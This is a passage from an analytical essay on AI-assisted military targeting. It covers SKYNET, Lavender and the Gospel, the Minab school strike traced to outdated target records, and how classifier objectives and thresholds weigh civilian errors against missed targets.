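The NSA's staff were also encouraged that, of the 500 phones with the highest scores, 21 were already "tasked", meaning that the agency had selected them for surveillance. Chance would have produced fewer than one. The model was clearly finding people who interested the agency, but this does not show that they were couriers, and Zaidan's case suggests that the agency's interest was a poor guide to whether someone was a courier.

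The slides became notorious in 2016 through an Ars Technica article, which the Benton Institute summarises under the same title, *The NSA’s SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people*. Patrick Ball, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, called the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic". In SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people*, he said that random forests are a good method, but that the training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation was inadequate.

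Ball's criticism holds up, but the slides do not support the claim about deaths. The slides describe the results as preliminary, measure success by surveillance and do not mention strikes. Jim Treinen, a security researcher whom SC Magazine also interviewed, thought the algorithm probably had an advisory role. The evidence for the claim is a 2014 remark by a former director of both the CIA and the NSA, "we kill people based on metadata", meaning records of calls and locations. The remark makes it plausible that phone records like SKYNET's contributed to strikes, but it does not link any death to SKYNET.

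### Lavender

Much more is known about how Israel used Lavender, though most of it comes from anonymous sources. +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war and worked with AI-generated targets. They said the software gives almost every one of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant.

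The technical details come from public statements by Israeli officers. In February 2023 the head of Unit 8200's AI centre, "Colonel Yoav", gave a lecture at Tel Aviv University about a system for finding "dangerous people". Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander* reports that the system starts from a list of people already incriminated and does in seconds what once took hundreds of investigators weeks. Human Rights Watch identifies the method in the lecture as positive-unlabelled learning and believes the system was either Lavender or another tool built on the same technology.

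Human Rights Watch adds that the method relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork". This is too harsh as a description of the mathematics, since the ranking is sound when both assumptions hold. But by the officers' account, Lavender's training data met neither assumption.

A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely, applying it to employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, including civil defence workers, who rescue people from bombed buildings. If these workers tend to call hospitals and police stations at night and hurry to places that have just been hit, a model trained on them as positive examples will associate those habits with membership and raise the score of any nurse or volunteer who shares them. The source likewise argued that such training would make the system select other civilians by mistake,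 even if one considers ministry staff legitimate targets.

The officers said the people Lavender wrongly flagged included police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, men with the same name and nickname as an operative, and people using a phone that an operative once owned.

Officers also chose the score at which a person became a target, and they changed it. A senior officer called B. said that on days without targets "we attacked at a lower threshold" because superiors kept demanding more. At its peak the system marked about 37,000 people, or 1.6% of the population. B. said that this number depended on the threshold, and that when the army defined operatives more broadly, the software brought up "all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers". The figure of 37,000 is therefore not a count of militants.

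According to the sources, the army at first used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people the system had marked and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved sweeping use of the lists, and officers no longer had to look at the raw intelligence behind a name.

For the one remaining check, B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, listening to whether the voice on the phone was a man's, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. This would catch a phone that a militant had given to his wife but not one he had given to his son or brother, and B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes were of this second kind. Other software, called Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a marked man came home, so a wrong label could also lead to his family being killed.

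Ten percent of 37,000 is 3,700 people. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so this is not an estimate of wrongful deaths. The error rate probably also differed from the sample's, and was likely higher on days when officers lowered the threshold.

### How a loose definition hides errors

The check of several hundred names measured how often the system's labels matched the army's own definition of an operative. It could not show whether that definition was too broad, because a test cannot reveal errors that its labels share with the training data. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* makes this point in passing when it describes the 10% as errors "even by its own lax criteria".

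In a hypothetical example, the system flags 1,000 people and reviewers find that 900 match the military's definition. Of those 900, 100 are civil defence workers, whom a stricter definition would exclude.

| | Military's definition | Stricter definition |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged people who count as militants | 900 | 800 |
| Flagged people who do not | 100 | 200 |
| Precision | 90% | 80% |

The software and the people it flagged are the same in both columns, but the second column shows twice as many civilians. A larger sample would not correct this error. With 400 names, chance would move a result of 90% by about three points either way, much less than the ten-point difference caused by the definition. Only a reviewer who applies the legal test independently of the training labels could find the 100 civilians missing from the first column.

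Nobody outside the army knows how many civil defence workers were in Lavender's training set or in the sample, so the real gap could be smaller or larger than in this example.

### Israel's account and its defenders

Israel rejects most of what the officers said. In a 2024 response to the Guardian, the IDF called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed groups, and said it was not a list of people eligible for attack. The IDF also denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether a person is one.

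In a longer account, last updated in October 2026, the IDF says that Lavender organises information analysts have already gathered and assessed, and that staff regularly update and verify it. It says an analyst must examine the evidence independently before identifying anyone as a target, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification. A commander then decides whether to strike after assessing the expected civilian harm in that case. According to the IDF, a person's presence in the database cannot be the sole basis for any of these decisions.

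The IDF argues that such tools make analysts better informed and so less prone to error. In a statement carried by The Jerusalem Post, it said that, if anything, they had "minimized collateral damage". This could well be true of some uses. A database showing an analyst that a phone had changed hands last month would prevent the mistake that B. called the most common. But Israel has published no error rates to support the claim.

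Two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, defend the process along similar lines. Elliott's *Expedient or Reckless* reports their view that these tools do only "very preliminary" work, and that legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers then review the recommendations. Mimran says the reviewers sometimes reject them. Cox, a former military lawyer, replied to Elliott by urging extreme caution about press accounts based on unnamed sources. He added that lawyers cannot review every target file in a war of this size, and that better technology can reduce incidental harm.

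Some of +972's sources defended Lavender too. B. said he trusted statistics far more than a soldier whose friend had been killed two days earlier. His point is reasonable, because Lavender should be compared with the people who would otherwise have chosen the targets, and many of them were grieving and angry. But the sources also said that in earlier wars Israel had bombed only senior commanders in their homes. Without Lavender, Israel would probably not have bombed the homes of many of the men the system marked as junior militants.

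The broadest part of Israel's denial is hard to reconcile with Colonel Yoav's lecture. A system that uses a list of known dangerous people to find others is predicting who is dangerous, whatever it is called. The narrower claim in the 2026 text, that the tools do not select targets autonomously or replace the analyst, is compatible with the officers' account that a person always gave the final approval.

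The remaining disagreement is about how much that person did. According to Elliott, Israel describes how its tools and procedures are supposed to work, while the officers describe what happened in the first weeks of the war. He notes that the IDF did not explicitly deny the 20-second reviews. Written rules are weak evidence of what people did under pressure, and the pressure seems to have been great. The IDF announced that it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour.

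The officers' testimony also leaves it unclear how many strikes followed from an unchecked score. One officer said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two, yet the approval to rely on Lavender reportedly came about two weeks in. Another said that the army put everyone Lavender had marked into the tracking software some weeks later. These accounts may concern different units or periods. Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the army used these tools. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that nobody can fully judge the reports without access to the systems. Records of who reviewed each name, and for how long, would settle most of the dispute.

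### The Gospel

Israel uses a related tool, The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), for buildings and other structures. The IDF says it first used The Gospel in operations in 2021. It says the software combines data from many sources and suggests objects that are more likely to have a military link. An analyst must then investigate the suggestion and get it approved.

Human Rights Watch cites media reports that list a wider range of targets: military sites such as tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", large civilian structures that the army attacks to shock the population into pressuring Hamas. Human Rights Watch infers that The Gospel probably also uses positive-unlabelled learning, but less is known about The Gospel than about Lavender.

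Buildings raise the same labelling problem as people. A house looks the same whether a commander meets his officers there or sleeps there, but the law treats the two cases differently. Elliott suggests that The Gospel proposes an address when several reports about a militant mention it, and that address will often be his family's home. If so, when a man is wrongly labelled a militant, the evidence against the house is wrong too.

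### Bias in the labels

Labels also depend on whom an army has chosen to watch. For example, two districts might each have 10,000 men, including 200 militants. The army has informers in the first district and has identified 100 of the militants there, but only 20 in the second. A model that uses addresses will rate a man in the first district five times as likely to be a militant, although militants are equally common in both. Civilians in the first district are more exposed to attack because the army had informers there.

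Broad legal categories can have a similar effect. Human Rights Watch points out that Israel's military has banned Palestinian human rights organisations in the West Bank as terrorist groups and has detained people for belonging to them. If trainers took their positive examples from such lists, the model would learn to associate activism with militancy. Human Rights Watch presents this as a risk and has no evidence that Lavender's trainers used those lists.

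In the reported use of Lavender, checking only that a target was male corrected the model's mistakes about women but did not protect civilian men wrongly marked as combatants. Age offered little more protection, since one source said that the system had marked some minors and that being over 17 "was not a condition".

Developers could look for such biases by comparing precision across districts, ages and occupations. Overall precision of 90% could reflect 95% in one district and 60% in another. The comparison would require enough checked cases from each group, and reviewers who judged whether each person was a militant without seeing the system's score.

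## Out-of-date target records and the Minab school strike

A model trained on good images and precise labels can still recommend a school as a target, because in use it relies on records that other people have written, such as coordinates, building types and old intelligence reports. If the database lists a school as a barracks, software that is excellent at identifying barracks from those records will select the school. An error of this kind in a US target database led to the strike on an elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026.

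More training does not fix out-of-date records, and testing will not reveal the errors if the testers use records they know to be correct. Errors also accumulate as records age. Suppose that 1% of a country's military buildings are converted to civilian use each year (an invented figure), and that software selects buildings listed as military and makes no mistakes of its own. If the records are one year old, about 10 of every 1,000 buildings it selects are civilian. If they are ten years old, about 96 are, because 0.99 to the tenth power is about 0.904.

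Target records can realistically be ten years old. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some US target data was 10 or 20 years old, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which cites a Los Angeles Times investigation. An outdated map reportedly led to the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

### The school and its record

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood on the same block as buildings of the Revolutionary Guard's navy, which US forces had good reason to attack. Satellite images from 2013 show the school building inside the naval compound, but by 2016 a fence separated the two. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, the site also lost its watchtowers in those years and gained three public entrances, blue and pink walls, and a sports field marked out on the asphalt. AP (2026) found in its reconstruction of the attack that some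 pupils were children of officers at the base and others came from local families.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which runs the Pentagon's main target database, kept listing the building as part of the base. That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule.

In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool was not linked to the target database. An unnamed US official told AP that the analyst had identified the building as a school, and that the people who developed the targets never knew this. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) wrote that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target".

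In July, three unnamed sources told CNN that the target-development platform also carried repeated general alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior commanders ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Yuan (2026), in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, a summary of the CNN story for China's Xinhua news agency, adds that both MIDB and MARS marked the Iranian records as needing an update before use. Pentagon leaders were pressing for targets quickly, so analysts first updated records of the mobile targets that most threatened US forces, such as missile launchers and aircraft. This order made sense for protecting troops, and records of mobile targets go stale fastest, but it left the records of fixed sites as they had been written years before.

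### Recommendation, approval and strike

It is less clear how the school got from the database to the first day's strikes. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) says the compound was probably on a list that the US had compiled over decades and that Central Command maintained. Bloomberg later reported that Maven recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Both could be true if Maven picked the site from records used to compile that list.

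Military lawyers normally examine target lists, and reviewers recheck them in the 24 to 48 hours before an attack. Just Security points out that a lawyer who relied on the DIA's label would not have found the error. Staff can also vet targets, an optional step in which they check whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone requested vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

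Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 on the morning of 28 February, a school day, and staff at the school in Minab started phoning parents to collect their children. At least two missiles then hit the school. Some sources counted three, and accounts of the time of the strike differ by up to an hour and a half. A Red Crescent doctor quoted by Airwars (2026) said that after the first explosion the staff moved a group of pupils to the prayer room, which the second missile hit. Experts identified fragments as parts of a Tomahawk cruise missile, and the United States is the only country in the war known to use Tomahawks.

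Airwars estimates that the strike killed between 157 and 168 people. The 157 have all been identified by name and include 123 children, none older than 13, and 26 staff members. Iranian state media reported the higher figure soon after the strike. In April the prosecutor of Minab county lowered the official count to 156, including an unborn child. At least 95 people were injured.

### Conflicting explanations

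On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported a US military inquiry's preliminary finding that Central Command officers had created the strike coordinates from outdated DIA data (summarised in Human Rights Watch, 2026). According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, officials said new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they called "human error in wartime". A week later, Albergotti's sources also blamed people, namely the thousands of analysts who build target lists.

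In September, Bloomberg published an account from officials familiar with the Pentagon's unpublished investigation. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) relays the main findings, which again include old intelligence and also "heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems".

| Account | Explanation | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times, 11 March | Old DIA data and human error; new technology unlikely to be the cause | Unnamed officials and people briefed on the preliminary inquiry |
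| Albergotti, 18 March | Analysts missed changes in imagery and public information about the school | Former military officials and unnamed people familiar with the campaign |
| AP, 2 July | One analyst knew it was a school, but the knowledge did not spread | One unnamed US official |
| CNN, 7 July, relayed by The New Arab | Commanders ignored warnings that the intelligence was old | Three unnamed sources |
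| Bloomberg, September, relayed by Chennamkulath | Old data, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI | Unnamed officials familiar with the investigation |

Satellite images, video and missile fragments independently support the accounts of the site's history and the type of weapon used. Almost everything reported about what happened inside the US military, including the 2019 note, the ignored warnings and Maven's recommendation, comes from unnamed officials. Some of these officials may have had reasons to shift blame to another office, or away from a system their own office runs.

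The accounts agree that the target record was out of date and differ mainly over AI's role. Reporting on that role was already inconsistent in March. The same Arms Control Association article calls it unclear, but also says the preliminary assessment found that the site had joined "an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision". CBS News could not verify whether anyone had used Claude, the language model inside Maven, in this strike.

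Human error and reliance on AI are compatible explanations for the strike. A post on Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, questions whether investigators can separate human error from systems that shape how people process intelligence. According to Just Security, Maven did not create the wrong classification but may have passed it on with "a false aura of analytical confidence", which is one way human error and reliance on AI could combine. An officer who sees a site on a ranked list may assume that it has already been checked.

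Crootof (2026) argues in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that the fault lies in how the Pentagon selects targets, whether or not AI was involved. The Belgrade bombing supports her argument, because an out-of-date record led to that attack without any machine learning. AI still matters if it let planners prepare so many targets that nobody had time to check the less important ones. The public evidence does not show how planners would have used the extra days in a slower campaign, so it is unclear whether one would have spared the school.

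Albergotti goes further, writing that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because a deeper look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have prevented it. The school had been online for years, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. But the argument applies only to software set up to look for such evidence. If Bloomberg is right about the recommendation, Maven as it stood in February did not catch the error.

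### The investigations

The US military opened a formal investigation in March. By July much of the work was complete and Central Command was reviewing the findings. But CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) cites three sources who said leaders had held off on ordering the intelligence review that normally follows such a strike. Kaine asked Hegseth to explain by 14 August why the school had stayed on the list. The inquiry was still unpublished in late October. By contrast, after the Kabul drone strike of 2021, the Pentagon took responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

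The US government has not formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, while President Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us."

A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds in September to believe the United States had committed war crimes in Iran (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). Early in the war, Just Security argued more narrowly that attacking a school breaks the rule of distinction, subject to the US view that a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target is military is enough. It also argued that failing to check a fixed site against available images separately breaks the duty to verify. However, a war crime generally requires intent, and a database error falls well short of that. Dereliction of duty under US military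 law would be easier to prove.

That analysis assumed that nobody had specifically warned the commanders about the misclassification. The alerts described in CNN's July report were about old intelligence in general, so ignoring them does not show that a commander knew the building was a school. But the report makes it much harder to argue that the military did everything feasible to verify the target.

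### What could have stopped the strike

One remedy is to give each record an expiry date, after which nobody can use it until someone has checked it again. CNN's sources suggest that a warning alone is too weak, so the software would have to block the target. If each check took half an hour, 50 analysts working ten hours a day would need five days to recheck 5,000 expired records. That is a modest delay when the attacker chooses the day the war begins.

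The harder problem is deciding what counts as a check. If Kaine is right that the military kept revalidating the school, each revalidation would have reset the expiry date and made the record look current. A useful rule would require a recent image and some positive evidence of the building's current use.

Change-detection software could supply part of that evidence. It lines up two satellite images of the same place, corrects for differences such as light and season, and marks the areas that still differ. At Minab, the marked areas would have included the fence, the entrances and the sports field.

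The result of comparing images depends on which older image analysts choose. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the imagery used for the target was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019, three years after the fence appeared. Comparing images from 2019 and 2026 would have shown a school in both and perhaps no change worth marking. Analysts need to start from the image behind the original label, in this case one from 2013 or earlier. If the reported age is right, reviewers could have seen the fence in the imagery they already had, if something had prompted them to question the label.

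Under the usual procedure Albergotti describes, reviewers ask for a computer comparison only after they notice something odd. A check meant to catch what people overlook should run on every target. Suppose 100 of 10,000 listed sites have become civilian, and the software flags 90 of these along with 1,500 sites that merely have new roofs or car parks. Analysts would then examine 1,590 sites instead of 10,000, but ten civilian sites would go unflagged. The software also cannot distinguish a new fence around a school from one added to make a barracks more secure.

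One of CNN's sources said that a separate surveillance tool had detected the changes at the Minab site, but that the findings never reached the target database. According to the Los Angeles Times, at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the main target database. Linking them looks like the most direct remedy, because the US government apparently already had the correct information.

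Linked records can conflict, and someone has to decide which one takes precedence. In 2019 an official classification would probably have taken precedence over one analyst's note. A safer rule would bar an attack on any site until conflicts in its records are resolved, which fits the legal presumption that a school is civilian in case of doubt. An enemy could exploit this rule by listing a headquarters as a school on a public map, so a conflict should send the file to a person for review instead of permanently removing the target.

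More time would help reviewers only if they also had older images to compare with the new ones. They had years to catch this error and repeatedly passed the building in review. Albergotti notes that without older images, they had little reason to doubt that the area was military. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a moribund career field and said he could barely find people for it as early as 2017.

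The Pentagon hired about 166 people after a 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm, according to Crootof, who also cites a finding that misidentification caused half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. The plan called for mapping where civilians were in real time before an attack, according to Allam (2026) in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Wes Bryant, who worked at its main office, told AP that the cuts had stopped the office's updates to the no-strike lists, which everyone knew were out of date. A current no-strike list that included the school could have prevented the attack even if the target database was wrong.

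### Central Command's changes

Since the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report from September. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Central Command has added more open-source intelligence and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

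These changes match the failures at Minab fairly well. A search of public sources should catch a school with a website, a painted pitch and a business listing. A village clinic with no online presence would be harder to catch, and the lack of a flag could reassure a hurried reviewer who would otherwise have checked the site. There seems to be no public test of how many out-of-date records the new checks find.

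Maven still cannot correct the official databases. If it flags a building and an analyst drops the target, the old label stays until someone at the responsible agency changes it. Anyone who uses those records without the new checks can make the same mistake. Correcting records takes staff, and Central Command's civilian-harm team, whose job was to look for civilians, has shrunk from ten people to one, as Zhang (2026) reports in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*.

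## Turning a military objective into a training objective

Even with good images, correct labels and current records, the developer of a targeting system has to turn an order such as "find the enemy's launchers" into a training objective, a number that the system is trained to optimize. That number leaves out much of what a commander would mean by the order, including how much worse it is to mark a school bus as a target than to miss a launcher.

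### From an order to a number

The simplest measure of failure is a count of wrong answers. Annotators label each image "launcher" or "not a launcher", and the developer counts how often the model disagrees. Training cannot use this count directly, because a tiny adjustment to the model usually leaves it unchanged and so gives no hint of which way to adjust. Most classifiers train on a smoother substitute, called cross-entropy or log loss:

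loss for one image = −ln(probability the model gave to the correct label)

If the model rates a real launcher 90% likely to be a launcher, the loss is 0.11. If it rates it only 10% likely, the loss is 2.30. A civilian lorry rated 90% likely to be a launcher also adds 2.30, because the model gave the correct label only 10%. Training reduces the sum of these losses, in which overlooking a launcher counts the same as mistaking a lorry for one.

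Facts that the labels omit do not affect the model's score. A launcher counts the same whether it is aimed at a city or rusting in a depot, and whether it is in a field or beside a clinic. A lorry with thirty passengers counts the same as an empty one. A model can therefore reach a perfect score without any measure of collateral harm. Developers may reasonably leave these matters to the people who review the model's output, but the reviewers then need time and information to consider them.

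Counting every error equally can also favour one kind of error. The overall error is a weighted sum of two error rates, as *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning* (2021) points out, and the weights depend on how common each class is in the data. Suppose 90% of the vehicles in a region are civilian, but only half of those in the training set are. Wrongly marking an extra 1% of civilian vehicles as military causes nine times as many errors in the region as missing an extra 1% of military vehicles, but the same number in the training set. Training on that set without a correction therefore counts each wrongly marked civilian vehicle as one ninth of a missed target.

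### Putting a weight on civilian errors

A developer who thinks one kind of error is worse can say so with a weight, w:

cost = w · false positives + false negatives

The weight is the number of missed targets that count as much as one civilian wrongly marked. Suppose a developer tests two models on the same data. Model A wrongly marks 5 civilians and misses 60 targets, while model B wrongly marks 25 civilians and misses 20 targets. (The numbers are invented.)

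| Weight | Cost of model A | Cost of model B | Lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 1 | 65 | 45 | B |
| w = 2 | 70 | 70 | Tie |
| w = 10 | 110 | 270 | A |

Model B finds 40 more targets than model A but wrongly marks 20 more civilians as targets. That is one more civilian for every two more targets found, so the models tie at w = 2. Anyone who prefers B accepts this exchange, even if they never wrote down a weight.

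Choosing w during development is a judgement about civilian life, made perhaps years before a commander knows which town the system will be used over. Ordinary training uses w = 1 by default. No military seems to have published the values of w used to train its targeting models, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone considered what w should be.

The right value of w depends partly on how well people check the system's output, because a wrong mark harms nobody if an analyst rejects it. A developer who expects an hour's review of each target might defensibly choose a low w, but that would be far too low if the force later cut the review to a minute. A launcher that the system misses may also go on to kill civilians elsewhere, so w does not simply measure the value placed on a life.

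Developers can also apply the weight outside the training formula. *How to Control the Error Rates of Binary Classifiers* (2020) describes methods that change the data before training, for instance by repeating the civilian examples, and methods that adjust the model's answers afterwards. If the model's probabilities are accurate, a weight of 10 is equivalent to marking only objects with at least a 91% chance of being targets. An operator who lowers the cut-off score in the field therefore also lowers the weight.

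### Setting a hard limit

The main alternative is for the developer to set a maximum false-positive rate and then look for the model that misses the fewest targets without exceeding it. Statisticians call this the Neyman-Pearson approach, and *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* (2011) lists target recognition among its uses.

Suppose the test of models A and B included 1,000 civilian vehicles, and a model may mistake at most 1% of them, or 10, for targets. Model A passes with 5 mistakes and model B fails with 25, however many more real targets B finds.

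The two methods differ most when someone rates the targets' military value very high. Suppose the value placed on each target is v, the civilian weight stays at 10, and we add a model C that marks everything. Model C misses no targets but wrongly marks all 1,000 civilian vehicles.

| Value of each target | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of C | Choice by weighted cost | Choice under the 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
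| v = 1 | 110 | 270 | 10,000 | A | A |
| v = 10 | 650 | 450 | 10,000 | B | A |
| v = 500 | 30,050 | 10,250 | 10,000 | C | A |

Under a weighted penalty, a high enough target value can justify any number of civilian errors. In wartime there is pressure to rate targets highly, especially launchers that could hit a city. Higher ratings do not change a hard limit. Someone would have to raise the limit itself, which is at least a visible decision that a superior or a court can ask them to explain.

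A hard limit gives a model no credit for staying well below it. A model D that wrongly marks 10 civilian vehicles and misses 58 targets would beat model A, even though it makes twice as many civilian errors to find two more targets. A developer can avoid this by also weighting civilian errors that fall within the limit. The limit also restricts the error rate rather than the total, so a system that examines 100,000 civilian vehicles may wrongly mark 1,000 of them and still comply.

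A developer also cannot guarantee that the system will stay within the limit in use. *Imbalanced classification* (2020) warns that a model tuned to meet the limit on the developer's data still has a real chance of exceeding it on the wider population. One remedy is to set a stricter cut-off, based on the model's scores for a sample of known civilian examples. To be 95% sure of staying below 1%, the developer needs at least 299 such examples and a cut-off above the score of every one, because a model with a true error rate of 1% would still have a 5% chance of making no errors on all 299. For a limit of 0.1%, the developer needs about 3,000. A military with 50 pictures of ambulances cannot give either assurance for ambulances. The calculation also assumes that the sample resembles what the system will encounter in use, and in war it often does not.

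### Speed and volume as objectives

The people who run a targeting system have objectives too. If a headquarters judges its staff by targets per day or by the time from detection to strike, they will tend to choose the software settings and working habits that improve those figures. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of unexpected AI behaviour, cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a goal.

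Suppose 10% of the files that software sends to analysts are wrong. A careful analyst who spends 20 minutes on each file gets through 30 in a ten-hour shift, rejects three and approves 27 targets. A hurried analyst who spends two minutes on each file approves all 300, of which about 30 are wrong. The hurried analyst is eleven times as productive when productivity is measured in targets per day. Checking lowers an analyst's count both because it takes time and because it removes targets.

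Militaries had this problem before AI. In Vietnam, the US military's Hamlet Evaluation System measured control of the countryside by scoring each village, but local officials and advisers often supplied reports that were subjective or manipulated to look good.

Israel's campaign in Gaza is the most discussed recent example. The Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* reports that AI tools let the army identify as many targets in one month as it once did in a year. *The Israeli Military's Use of AI in Gaza* (Sylvia, 2025) cites a February 2024 Breaking Defense headline that put the air force's total at 31,000 targets in four months, or roughly 250 a day. One of Lavender's users recalled that superiors kept demanding more targets.

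RUSI concluded in 2024 that Israel's use of AI had been "more about speed than accuracy". It argued that the army had used AI tools to expand and speed up its targeting, when the same tools could have given analysts a fuller picture of each target. RUSI based this argument on the number of strikes, press accounts of very short reviews and the lack of any sign that the army was learning from its mistakes. On the last point, it notes +972 Magazine's claim that the army stopped assessing the damage from strikes on junior militants. If this is true, commanders knew how many of these targets they had struck but had no count of the errors.

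The number of strikes alone does not prove that accuracy fell, because an army that had decided on an intense bombing campaign would strike many targets whether or not its software was accurate. RUSI also had no access to the systems, and Israel disputes the press accounts. But the reported end of damage assessments is better evidence for RUSI's view than the pace of the bombing, because an army that wanted accuracy would measure it.

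The emphasis on speed is official policy in the United States. In a memo of 9 January, the Pentagon (Department of War, 2026) ordered its AI office to set measures of "deployment velocity" and "operational cycle-time" for seven leading projects and report them monthly. One project is developing AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The Pentagon wrote that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". It listed testing and evaluation among the possible "blockers" to remove. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the speed measures would become "the new benchmarks for programs across the department", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

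Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the policy measures success by the rate of adoption instead of reliability. This is slightly unfair, since the memo also calls for measures of "mission impact" and says they should guide funding. Deployment velocity is also about how fast software reaches its users, not how fast they strike. Still, the memo sets no measure of wrong targets or civilian harm. A project leader who delays a release for a month to fix false positives will look worse in the monthly report, and none of the listed measures requires the report to show the benefit.

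Militaries have good reasons to want speed. A mobile launcher may fire and leave within minutes, and soldiers and civilians can die if the response is slow. A force could keep measuring time to strike and report it alongside the share of approved targets later found to be wrong. It could also count a correctly rejected target as finished work, so the careful analyst in the example would get credit for all 30 files.

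### Whether an objective can include proportionality

None of the objectives described so far covers collateral harm, which the rule of proportionality governs. To build this rule into an objective, a developer would need to put numbers on the expected harm and the military advantage, and set a ratio at which the harm becomes excessive.

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) defines a minimum ratio of military advantage to harm and sets it at 15 in its worked examples. It uses this ratio and the chance that a target is civilian to calculate how much human control a cyber weapon needs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The result is 0.875 if the chance is 85%, and 0.98 if the target is certainly civilian. The arithmetic is sound, but the law of war contains no such ratio, and a different ratio would give different results.

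*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) simulates a person and an AI system planning an attack that could cut a hospital's data links. The attack's proportionality score stayed slightly positive, but the balance was fragile when uncertainty was high. The researchers chose the inputs, such as 0.50 for the person's expertise and 0.40 for the AI's competence, so the result is weak evidence of whether a real attack with that score would be lawful. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) has a more modest aim, which is to compare language models. It scores the expected harm from simulated strikes on civilian and dual-use sites and does not need to put a number on military advantage.

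Critics of such formulas argue that proportionality requires qualitative judgement. The Red Cross's commentary on Additional Protocol I says that the rule leaves commanders a fairly broad margin of judgement and should rest on common sense and good faith. Military advantage has no natural unit, and destroying a bridge may decide a battle on the day an enemy column has to cross it but achieve nothing a day later. Civilian harm includes injuries and damage to homes as well as deaths, and a formula would have to convert them all into one quantity. RUSI considers it unlikely that anyone has programmed the law of war into Israel's models, partly because the legal reasoning is so complex and abstract.

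A ratio also leaves out the duty to take precautions. Suppose an attack at noon would probably kill ten civilians, and the same attack at night would kill one and achieve as much. If both satisfy the ratio, a system that checks only the ratio will accept the noon attack, even though the law requires the attacker to wait for night if that is feasible.

But commanders already use numbers to apply the rule. The Arab Reform Initiative, which agrees that the rule is subjective, says that applying it "comes down to numbers". It cites a New York Times investigation that found Israel had raised its limit on expected civilian deaths per strike in Gaza from 10 to 20, and had allowed harm to more than 100 civilians in some cases. In Iraq and Afghanistan, US forces used a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", the number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander needed a superior's approval.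 The value was reportedly 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Pentagon had dropped the term from its doctrine by 2018. Militaries also use software to estimate collateral damage, based on a weapon's effects and the number of people likely to be nearby.

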